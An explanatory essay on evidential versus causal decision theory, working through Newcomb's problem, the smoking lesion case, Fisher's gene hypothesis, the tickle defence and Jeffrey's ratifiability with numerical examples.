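# Failures of Evidential Decision Theory and the Search for a Better Theory

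## Two ways to value an act: as evidence and as a cause

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is uncertain what her choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that she should average the values of each act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the act with the highest average. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them, so an act does well if it would be good news to learn that one had done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the results they would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The two rankings are the same for nearly every choice that people face. Where they differ, critics of EDT object that an agent who follows it will pay money, or give up something harmless, merely to avoid a bad sign. Two newer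 proposals, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory, grew out of dissatisfaction with both EDT and CDT.

### The ingredients and the two formulas

A woman leaving for work has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The states, here rain and no rain, are the ways the world might be, for all she knows, that affect the result. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which covers everything she ultimately cares about, such as arriving soaked or arriving dry after carrying an umbrella across town. Her credences are her degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities, and her utilities are numbers for how much she wants each outcome. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so she can set the zero anywhere.

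Suppose arriving dry without an umbrella has a utility of 0. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 2, and getting soaked lowers it by 10. Based on the morning forecast, she is 30% confident that it will rain. Leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Taking it has an expected utility of −2, because she stays dry whether or not it rains. She should take it, and both EDT and CDT recommend doing so.

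Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in a single notation, following Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. They split each state into two parts. K stands for the factors over which the act has no causal influence, and C for the factors over which it has some. In the umbrella case K is the weather and C is whether her clothes get wet. With Pr for credence and u for utility, the value of an act A is

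$$V(A)=\sum_K \Pr(K\mid A)\sum_C \Pr(C\mid KA)\,u(KCA) \qquad \text{(EDT)}$$

$$U(A)=\sum_K \Pr(K)\sum_C \Pr(C\mid KA)\,u(KCA) \qquad \text{(CDT)}$$

The inner sum is the same in both lines. For a fixed background K, it averages the utility of whatever the act might bring about, so EDT does give an act credit for its effects. The lines differ only in the outer sum, where CDT weights each background by how likely the agent thinks it is, and EDT weights it by how likely she thinks it is given that she performs the act. Gallow describes a follower of CDT as trying to improve the world she finds herself in, and a follower of EDT as trying to give herself good news about it.

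That one term can reverse a decision. Suppose the woman's diary shows that over the past year she took her umbrella on 40% of days. It rained on 60% of the days when she took it and 10% of the days when she left it, or 30% of days overall. With these figures, the CDT formula still gives −2 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it. But the EDT formula now gives 0.1 × (−10) = −1 for leaving it, so under EDT she would go out without it, because the days when she does so are mostly dry.

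That would be a silly way to decide, but EDT does not require it, because credences based on the diary are wrong for someone who has read the forecast.

### Common causes, screening off and intervention

Umbrella and rain go together in the diary because low pressure is a common cause of both. In a causal diagram, arrows run from "low pressure" to "rain" and to "forecast", and another runs from "forecast" to "umbrella". No arrow joins "umbrella" and "rain". The act and the outcome are therefore correlated, though neither causes the other.

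Once the woman has seen this morning's forecast of a 30% chance of rain, the fact that she is reaching for the umbrella adds nothing to what she knows about the weather, so Pr(rain | umbrella and forecast) = Pr(rain | forecast). The forecast screens off the correlation. The diary mixed days with gloomy forecasts and days with bright ones, and among days with the same forecast the link between umbrella and rain disappears. Pr(K | A) therefore equals Pr(K) for her, and the two theories give the same verdicts.

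If a neighbour who has not seen the forecast sees her walk past with an umbrella, he should expect rain. If instead he tosses a coin each morning and hands her an umbrella on heads, he learns nothing about the weather from the umbrella she then carries. In the first case he observes her act, and in the second he sets it by intervention. On the diagram, an intervention removes every arrow that points into "umbrella" and leaves the rest. It can still affect things further down the diagram, such as the state of her clothes, but not things further up. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this way of reasoning, writes Pr(K | do(A)) for the probability of K after an intervention that sets A. If A has no influence on K, this is simply Pr(K).

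CDT therefore treats the agent's own choice as an intervention, while EDT treats it as something she also observes. Each has some claim to be the natural view. The woman decides whether to carry the umbrella, but causes also act on her, and her choice may be evidence of what they are.

The two theories can disagree only if the act is still correlated with some background factor given everything the agent knows when she chooses, which is rarely true of carrying an umbrella.

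### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts she will take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the opaque box empty. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left.

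Let utility go by dollars. Whether the opaque box is full is a background factor K, since nothing the agent does now can change it. Under EDT she weights that factor by its probability given each act:

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{two boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

One-boxing wins by $979,000. Under CDT she uses a single probability p that the box is full, whichever act she is considering:

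$$U(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$U(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so she can choose without having an opinion about what is in the box.

The conflict doesn't require a predictor that is 99% accurate, only one slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, that is, whenever R is above 50.05%.

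Nozick's two principles were to maximise expected utility and to follow dominance, the rule that one should take an act that does better than its rival in every state. Without some restriction, dominance gives absurd advice. If we divide the umbrella case into the states "I get soaked" and "I stay dry", leaving the umbrella is better in both by 2 units, the disutility of carrying it. But the umbrella affects which of those states she ends up in. Causal decision theorists therefore restrict the rule to states that neither act can affect, and say that one act causally dominates another if it does better in every such state. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing. A defender of EDT will want to restrict the rule instead to states whose probability is the same whichever act one supposes, which excludes the contents of the opaque box. So an appeal to dominance restates the disagreement about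 Pr(K | A) and cannot settle it.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) treats the predictor's accuracy as a conditional probability, meaning that the predictor is right with probability R among people who take one box and with the same probability among people who take two. Overall accuracy would not be enough. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts "both" for everyone is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing, so EDT gives no reason to take one box.

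The other conditions on Neal's list mostly close loopholes. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the boxes are full, so her thinking cannot influence the forecast. She cares only about the money from this one episode and has no reputation to protect. Another condition is directly relevant to screening off. Nothing the agent knows, including private facts about herself and the inclinations she notices as she deliberates, should change her probability that the forecast is correct given her choice. Without that condition, she might notice in herself the trait that the predictor had relied on. She would then learn little more about the box from her choice, and the two formulas would again give closer results.

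On the ordinary reading, the causal diagram for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the one for the umbrella. Some feature of the agent, present when the predictor examined her, causes both her choice and the forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the box. Her choice has no effect on the contents. The smoking lesion problem, in which a hidden condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, also has this shape, though Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the two problems should be treated the same way.

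Some philosophers distrust the example because it is far-fetched. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has called it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection Ahmed edited, Spencer suggests that real cases with the same structure might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Neal disputes the last two, but argues that one could build the original set-up today with modest statistical prediction. He also argues that once people picture the mechanism, they will see that taking both boxes is right.

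He treats a nearly perfect predictor differently, because only a simulation of the agent's thoughts could be that accurate. If a simulated mind would be conscious, the agent could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the box to be full, and CDT would recommend taking only one box. Whether or not one accepts the claim about consciousness, the argument is a useful warning that CDT's answer depends on causal facts, which a story about a very accurate predictor can leave vague.

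### The charge of managing the news

The rule that philosophers now call EDT had no rival when Richard Jeffrey gave it its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Under this rule, the value of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by the agent's credence in each result given the act. Many readers liked that the rule doesn't mention causation, which is a notoriously difficult notion. Newcomb's problem later raised the suspicion that the rule was missing something.

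Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, supplied one of the first worked-out alternatives. They start from the way a person weighs a serious decision, by asking of each act what would happen if she did it. They take the answers to be propositions of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". One kind of expected utility uses the probabilities of these propositions, and the other uses Jeffrey's conditional probabilities. On their reading, the two differ in Newcomb's problem, because if the box is in fact full, it would be full whichever act the agent performed.

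David Lewis's *Causal decision theory*, published in 1981 and reprinted as Lewis (1988), gave the dispute much of its vocabulary. Lewis grants that Jeffrey's theory is simple, elegant and powerful, and that it works whenever the causal relations are right for it, "as they very often are". But he thinks that in Newcomb's problem and its relatives it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent picks an act because it is a good sign about matters she can't control, not because it does any good. His own version of CDT averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. He insisted on weighting these hypotheses by her unconditional credences, which are the Pr(K) of the second formula. He also thought the several causal theories then in circulation shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis.

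"Managing the news" is a good name for the mistake EDT is supposed to make, but Newcomb's problem does not show that one-boxers make it. Isaacs and Levinstein argue this even though they think EDT does manage the news. Someone who wants to know how well she will do if she performs A has reason to consider only the possibilities in which she performs it, and among those K has probability Pr(K | A). Using Pr(K | A) for this purpose does not look foolish, though it can seem strange when A has no effect on K.

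Other theories also recommend one-boxing, but not because the act is evidence of a good outcome. A follower of FDT one-boxes because she takes the forecast to depend on the output of her own decision procedure. A follower of Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory does so because, before any forecast was made, she would have wanted to bind herself to taking one box. Since theories that reason differently from EDT can also recommend one-boxing, that recommendation alone doesn't show that EDT is wrong. Its critics need a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice that the other theories do not give.

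There is also a well-known argument for EDT, that one-boxers tend to leave rich and two-boxers do not, and causal decision theorists have a stock reply to it. Neither has persuaded a majority of philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, the latest edition of a large questionnaire for academic philosophers, found more support for two-boxing than for one-boxing, but well short of a majority. Of 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). These figures don't measure support for EDT, since followers of FDT or of Meacham's theory would also be among the one-boxers, and they don't show how many one-boxers would defend weighting the contents of the box by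 Pr(K | A).

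## The smoking lesion case

Critics of EDT use the smoking lesion case most often. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smoking is correlated with a lung cancer that is always fatal, but does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people who have it love smoking, and it gives 99% of them cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get cancer. She can't tell whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. She would enjoy smoking, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer.

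Smoking causes lung cancer in the real world, but the example stipulates that it doesn't, so that smoking is harmless in itself but still evidence of cancer. The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, as low pressure was of the umbrella and the rain.

### Working the numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares give smoking a utility equivalent to $1,000, which the woman gets whether or not she later dies of cancer. Escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The four possible outcomes are:

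| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refrain | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If she has the lesion, her 1% chance of avoiding cancer is worth $10,000. If she doesn't, her 99% chance is worth $990,000. In both cases, smoking adds $1,000 and doesn't change her chance of avoiding cancer.

To apply EDT we also need to know how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Suppose her probability for the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she refrains. Then

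$$V(\text{smoke}) = 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 10{,}000 + 0.2 \times 990{,}000 = 207{,}000$$

$$V(\text{refrain}) = 0.2 \times 10{,}000 + 0.8 \times 990{,}000 = 794{,}000$$

EDT recommends refraining, by a margin of $587,000. For CDT we need only her overall probability for the lesion, which is 0.5 if she thinks she is as likely to smoke as not:

$$U(\text{smoke}) = 1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 990{,}000 = 501{,}000$$

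$$U(\text{refrain}) = 0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 990{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

Any other probability for the lesion would leave the same gap of $1,000 in favour of smoking.

The correlation can be far weaker than this without changing EDT's answer. Write L for the lesion. Having it costs her $980,000 in expectation, so

$$V(\text{refrain}) - V(\text{smoke}) = 980{,}000\,[\Pr(L \mid \text{smoke}) - \Pr(L \mid \text{refrain})] - 1{,}000$$

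This is positive once the difference in brackets exceeds 1,000/980,000, or 1/980, which is about 0.1 percentage points. If supposing that she smokes moves her credence in the lesion from 50.0% to 50.2%, EDT recommends that she refrain. The threshold is so low because escaping cancer is worth far more to her than smoking. If escaping cancer were worth only $10,000 to her, supposing that she smokes would have to raise her credence in the lesion by more than 10 percentage points for EDT to recommend refraining.

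### From Nozick's inherited disease to Fisher's gene

Nozick's 1969 paper introducing Newcomb's problem also included a case of this kind. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died of a terrible inherited disease and carried an inherited tendency to choose an intellectual life. The other had neither. The son is deciding whether to become an academic or a professional athlete, and he somewhat prefers the academic life. Choosing it would be evidence that he will get the disease, so conditional expected utility favours sport. Nozick thought it absurd to choose a career on that basis.

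He also noted a difficulty with the example in a footnote. The son's preference for the academic life should be as strong a sign of the tendency as his choosing it. If so, he already has the bad news once he knows his preference, and choosing sport will not make it any less likely to be true. Nozick concluded that the example needs a tendency that the son's decisions reveal but that he can't estimate from his preferences, and he wasn't sure the details could be worked out coherently. The tickle defence of EDT later developed from this difficulty.

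In Gibbard and Harper's example, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, which would be unjust, and he fears a revolt. He has read that uncharismatic kings tend both to act unjustly and to be overthrown, but that their ignoble bearing, not their injustice, provokes the revolts. Sending for her would give him evidence that he lacks charisma without making a revolt any more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the lesion to Brian Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* (1980). In Skyrms's own example, a lesion of the artery wall leads people to eat more cholesterol, which is probably why the lesion in the smoking version is arterial.

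The idea that a gene might explain why smokers get cancer is older than any of these examples. It comes from R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and a founder of modern statistics, who argued for taking it seriously in several letters and lectures that he collected in the 1959 pamphlet *Smoking: The Cancer Controversy*. In the *British Medical Journal* in August 1957, Fisher offered two alternatives to the view that smoking causes lung cancer. Early cancer, or the inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be influenced by "a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". He repeated the second suggestion the following year in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, a letter to *Nature*. He also reported that among male twins in Germany, identical twins were clearly more alike in their smoking habits than non-identical ones.

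The twin data suggest that genes influence smoking, but the hypothesis also requires the same genes to influence cancer strongly enough to account for the whole correlation. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) recounts that experiments on animals showed that smoking can cause cancer, and that later studies of twins and of measured genotypes found that genetic differences contribute too little to explain the link. Fisher, a heavy smoker, was never convinced that smoking causes cancer.

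Whether Nozick or Skyrms had Fisher in mind is less clear, but Richard Jeffrey made the connection explicitly. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later chapter on problems like Newcomb's, considers a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis and is wondering whether to quit. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad form of the gene. People with it go on smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For people with the good form the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is then

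$$\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{continue}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.093$$

and the same calculation for quitting gives 0.025. With the utilities Jeffrey assigns, quitting comes out 1.8 units ahead. But if she were certain that she had the bad form, continuing would be ahead by 4.2 units, and if she were certain that she had the good form, by 4.96. She prefers to quit only because she doesn't know which form she has.

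### The objection premise by premise

The objection to EDT has four premises.

1. An agent could reasonably believe that smoking has no effect on her chance of cancer, and still think the lesion more probable given that she smokes than given that she refrains.
2. If the difference is greater than 1/980, EDT tells her to refrain.
3. She ought to smoke.
4. A correct theory of rational choice does not tell an agent to do what she ought not to do.

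If all four premises are true, EDT is not a correct theory of rational choice. Premise 2 is just the calculation above, and premise 4 is hard to deny if EDT is meant to be a theory of what an agent ought to do given her beliefs and desires. So whether the argument succeeds depends on premises 1 and 3.

Premise 3 has wide support. Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on Ahmed's defence of EDT in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that almost everyone agrees that refraining is the wrong advice. Smoking causally dominates refraining, but a defender of EDT will not accept that as a reason. Jeffrey's figures can be used to argue for smoking without mentioning causation. Suppose a doctor knows whether the woman has the lesion. If he told her, EDT would rank smoking $1,000 above refraining, whatever the answer. It seems odd for her to refrain now when she knows that either answer would change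 her mind. But someone allowed to look inside Newcomb's opaque box would also take both boxes whatever she saw, and plenty of philosophers still one-box. The lesion case is forceful mainly because so few people are tempted to say that she should refrain.

That reaction is harder to trust when the example is about smoking. Readers have to set aside their knowledge that smoking causes cancer, and anyone who hesitates to say "she should smoke" may simply be failing to do so. Another version of the case avoids this problem. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a parasite that people can catch from cats, and infected rodents reportedly lose some of their fear of cats. Suppose that in people the infection causes a fondness for cats and, separately, a serious illness. A woman would enjoy stroking a friendly cat that a vet has tested and found free of the parasite. People who stroke cats are more often infected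 than people who don't, but stroking this one can't infect her.

We can replace the lesion with the parasite and the pleasure of smoking with the pleasure of stroking the cat, and keep the same numbers. She should then leave the cat alone according to EDT and stroke it according to CDT. This version doesn't require the reader to deny any well-known fact, because the vet's test has ruled out the real danger. The advice to leave the cat alone looks at least as bad as the advice not to smoke, which is some evidence that the support for premise 3 doesn't come from confusion about cigarettes.

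Jeffrey accepts premise 3, at least for a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis. He thinks she would be foolish to quit, but he doubts that she is making a decision at all. If she is certain that her genes have fixed her chance of continuing at either 0.9 or 0.5, she can't bring that chance close to 0 or 1 by making up her mind, so neither quitting nor continuing is really an option for her. She is trying to discover what she is already committed to, so there is no decision for EDT to get wrong.

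That conclusion follows only if she treats the 0.9 as a limit on what her deliberation can achieve. She could instead accept that nine in ten smokers with the bad gene carry on, and still think it is up to her whether she is one of the nine. Many people think this way about statistics on dieting or divorce. But if she doesn't apply the figures to herself in Jeffrey's way, we need another account of what she can infer from them about her own case.

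### Frequencies and credences

The statement that smoking goes with an 80% chance of the lesion can mean either that 80% of smokers in a population have the lesion or that the woman's credence that she has it, supposing she smokes, is 80%. The formula for EDT contains only the credence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often fail to distinguish the two. His model includes a separate variable for the agent's beliefs about the population, and he defines a follower of EDT as someone who picks the act with the highest conditional expected utility according to those beliefs.

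An agent can know the frequency without having the matching credence. Suppose a scan shows that the woman has no lesion. The lesion is still as common among smokers, but her credence that she has it is now zero whether or not she smokes. EDT values smoking at $991,000 and refraining at $990,000, so she smokes. Less decisive information can have a similar effect. She may learn that the survey covered only people who took up smoking on impulse as teenagers, while she is forty and is deciding by comparing payoffs. It is then doubtful whether the 80% and 20% figures are relevant to her own choice.

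She can also have the credence when no such frequency exists. Someone who believed Fisher's pamphlet would think of quitting as good news about her genes, even though no gene explains the link between smoking and cancer. Schwarz therefore states the case in terms of what the agent is convinced of. He makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, where she only has to believe that someone has predicted her choice.

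The objection therefore requires, beyond a fact about smokers, an agent who still regards her own smoking as evidence of the lesion after taking account of everything she knows about herself. Premise 1 is that there could reasonably be such an agent. The tickle defence against this premise is that she can notice her own desire to smoke.

### The same pattern in medical statistics

Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause makes a treatment or habit appear to affect an outcome. In an interview archived by Cancer World (2017), a researcher from the early studies of smoking gives the example of alcohol. Drinkers get more lung cancer, but smokers tend to drink more, so someone who looked only at the figures on drinking would wrongly blame alcohol. Sjölander describes the smoking lesion as a standard example of confounding.

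The mistake is especially tempting with treatments, because doctors tend to give the strongest ones to the sickest patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and gives a new drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The deaths are as follows:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 32 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 33 of 100 |
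| Not given the drug | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

Overall, patients who took the drug died almost twice as often as those who did not. Yet the drug cut the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. At those rates, 45 of the 200 patients would have died if all had taken it, and 60 if none had. Anyone who read only the last column would wrongly withhold the drug.

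Sjölander expresses the difference with two comparisons of averages. The first is between people who actually smoke and people who don't. The second is between what would happen if everyone smoked and what would happen if nobody did. If half the population has the lesion, the second comparison gives $501,000 and $500,000, the figures that CDT produced earlier. A randomised trial estimates the second comparison. Researchers let chance decide who gets the drug, which breaks the link between treatment and severity and makes the trial an intervention in Pearl's sense.

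The comparison is slightly unfair to EDT. Someone who reads the last column as proof that the drug kills people is wrong about what causes what. The woman deciding whether to smoke knows that smoking is harmless, so she isn't making that mistake. If she follows EDT, she still refrains, because the theory ranks acts by their association with outcomes, even when the acts don't cause those outcomes.

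Under EDT, a patient who has read her chart and knows that her case is mild doesn't have to rely on the last column either. The chart screens off the link between treatment and severity, as the forecast did for umbrella and rain, so she takes the drug. The woman in the lesion case has no chart, but she might be able to infer from her own craving for a cigarette whether she has the lesion.

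## The tickle defence and ratifiability

The tickle defence of EDT makes the same point about the smoker that Nozick made about the son choosing a career. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, then noticing her craving already gives her evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Defenders of EDT who argue this way agree with its critics that she ought to smoke, but deny that EDT advises a reasonable agent to do otherwise.

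### A worked example

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it feel an urge to smoke, as do 10% of people without it. Suppose also that 80% of people with the urge smoke, as do 20% of people without the urge, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of non-smokers. With the payoffs used earlier, someone who relied on these two percentages alone would value smoking at $265,800 and refraining at $735,200.

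But the woman also knows that she feels the urge. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(L \mid \text{urge}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

and this stays at 0.9 whether she supposes that she smokes or that she refrains. So

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 10{,}000 + 0.1 \times 990{,}000 = 109{,}000$$

$$V(\text{refrain}) = 0.9 \times 10{,}000 + 0.1 \times 990{,}000 = 108{,}000$$

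EDT recommends smoking to a woman who feels the urge, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT. Her prospects are much worse than those of a woman who feels no urge, but refraining won't improve them. The woman with no urge should smoke too, if she would enjoy it just as much. Her expected payoff is $893,000 if she smokes and $892,000 if she refrains.

For the tickle defence to work, the urge has to account for practically all of the lesion's influence on her choice, not just most of it. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's willpower a little, so that among those who feel the urge, 82% of people with the lesion smoke and 78% of people without it do. Given the urge, her probability for the lesion is then 0.904 if she smokes and 0.880 if she refrains. That gap is enough for EDT to recommend refraining again, by about $22,500.

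### Eells's argument

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave a general reason to expect this in a 1981 paper and then in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. The defence takes its name from an example that Khan (2023) recounts in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. An agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once he has checked his finger, his choice gives him no further evidence about the money. Few agents can count on such a tickle, but Eells thought that a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires would always have the same effect. Philosophers call this proposition a metatickle.

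Let C be the common cause, T the true description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A her act and S the outcome she fears. Khan lays out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Beliefs and desires determine what a rational agent does, so C can influence A only by influencing them. Given T, the common cause makes no difference to the act: Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C).
2. The agent knows T, so for her Pr(T) = 1 and she can drop it from the formula: Pr(A | C) = Pr(A | not-C).
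3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so Pr(C | A) = Pr(C | not-A). Her act is no evidence of the common cause.
4. The act was evidence of the outcome only because it was evidence of the common cause. Therefore Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T), and EDT agrees with CDT.

The agent relies on causal beliefs here, since she has to think that the lesion works through her desires. But she uses them only to form her credences, and she still applies EDT to make her decision.

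Neal finds the defence perhaps too clever. He suspects that nearly everyone says "smoke" because they are thinking causally, and that the talk of tickles is an attempt to remove causation from the reasoning afterwards. He may be right about why people say it, but a defender of EDT only has to show that the theory gives the right advice, not that people reach it by thinking about tickles.

Another complaint is that the defence replaces the smoking lesion problem with a different one. Arif Ahmed, who endorses the defence, remarks that an agent who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, because the two theories agree about what she should do. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post sympathetic to evidential reasoning, claims that the defence doesn't apply to the standard medical cases and is trivial where it does apply. But even a trivial defence would leave critics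 of evidential decision theory without a counterexample if every agent of the kind they describe turned out to have a tickle.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey reached the same verdict without relying on the agent's knowledge of her desires. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he proposed that an agent should evaluate her acts with the credences she expects to have once she has made up her mind, not with the ones she starts from. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. This requires a gap between deciding and doing. The woman might decide to smoke and then find herself putting the packet away. If d<sub>A</sub> is the decision to do A, then A is ratifiable when, for every alternative B,

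$$V(A \mid d_A) \geq V(B \mid d_A)$$

where the right-hand side is the expected utility of performing B after having decided on A.

In the original calculation for the lesion case, her probability for the lesion was 0.8 if she smoked and 0.2 if she refrained. Suppose that all of this evidence comes from her final decision and none from the movement of her hand. If she has decided to smoke, the probability is 0.8 whether or not she goes through with it. Smoking is then worth $207,000 and backing out is worth $206,000, so smoking is ratifiable. If she has decided to refrain, refraining is worth $794,000 and smoking after all is worth $795,000, so refraining is not ratifiable. The test compares acts only under the same decision, so it does not use the comparison between $207,000 and $794,000 that made EDT look foolish.

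Jeffrey's idea improves on Eells's argument because the agent needs no insight into her desires and no theory of how the lesion works. She only has to suppose that she has made a decision. Khan points out that Jeffrey doesn't mention common causes, and that Brian Skyrms called Jeffrey's idea a hypothetical version of the metatickle defence.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a way around the tickle defence. Suppose the faulty gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Then carrying out the decision to smoke is evidence about the gene even after the agent has made it. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed replies that such an agent chooses only whether to try to smoke. Her trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz agrees, and the reply seems right because whether her attempt succeeds isn't up to her.

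The more serious trouble with ratifiability is that sometimes no act has it. In Gibbard and Harper's story Death in Damascus, a traveller learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting where people will be. Khan gives survival a utility of 10 and makes fleeing cost 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
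| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. If she has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. Whichever act she decides on, the other looks better. Plain EDT avoids this difficulty because it compares 0.1 for staying with −0.9 for fleeing, and so recommends staying in Damascus.

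Even if nothing she does in that predicament is quite rational, Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) makes it hard to say the same of every such case. In Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is nearly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. If he has decided to press, he thinks he is probably a psychopath and had better not. If he has decided not to press, he thinks he probably isn't one, and pressing looks attractive again. Neither act is ratifiable, yet he obviously shouldn't press. Plain EDT gives this correct answer, and its defender gives it up by insisting on ratifiability.

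A natural repair is to require a ratifiable act when there is one and otherwise to fall back on ordinary expected utility. This gives the right answer in Paul's case, but counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose the traveller can also hide in a cellar, an unpleasant option with a utility of −50, and that whenever Death foresees this he arranges something worth −100 in both cities. Once she has decided to hide, hiding looks best, so it is the only ratifiable act. The repaired rule therefore requires her to hide, even though she would expect a utility of 0.1 from staying in Damascus.

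### Agents who don't know what they want

If ratifiability doesn't work as a general requirement, a defender of EDT has to return to the tickle defence, which assumes that the woman knows her own desires. Schwarz sees no good reason to think that a rational agent must know them. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that without this knowledge she couldn't apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz calls that confused. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do so reliably without being able to report them, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

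Ahmed also suggests that she would discover the desire by deliberating. As she moves towards deciding to smoke, she becomes confident that she will smoke, and she learns from this about the desire behind it. Schwarz replies that this information comes too late. While she is still undecided, the supposition that she smokes is still bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, it is no longer news, but by then she has made up her mind. The expected utility conditional on refraining is also undefined at that point, because she gives refraining a probability of zero.

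Abram Demski built a detailed case with hidden desires in his 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, using agents that can't inspect their own utility functions. Schwarz offers another, with a gene in place of the lesion. Carriers want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else likes smoking only a little, if at all. The woman is not a carrier, but she doesn't know that.

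If smoking is worth $2,000,000 to carriers and the other numbers stay the same, every carrier smokes. The woman can therefore be confident that she isn't a carrier if she refrains. If she takes smoking as a sure sign of the gene, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. She refrains and loses a harmless pleasure worth $1,000 to her.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalisation of the lesion problem, the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and she can't tell which. Under one, smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and under the other it costs her $1. They concede Eells's 1984 point that it is contrived to have people choose while unsure of their own desires. They add that the problem is even less fair to EDT than this suggests, because it gives the agent false beliefs. If she lives among followers of EDT, none of them will smoke, so smoking can't be correlated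 with the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, the people around her would have to decide by some other rule without her knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the dilemma, and they base their own case against EDT on examples that the tickle defence doesn't answer.

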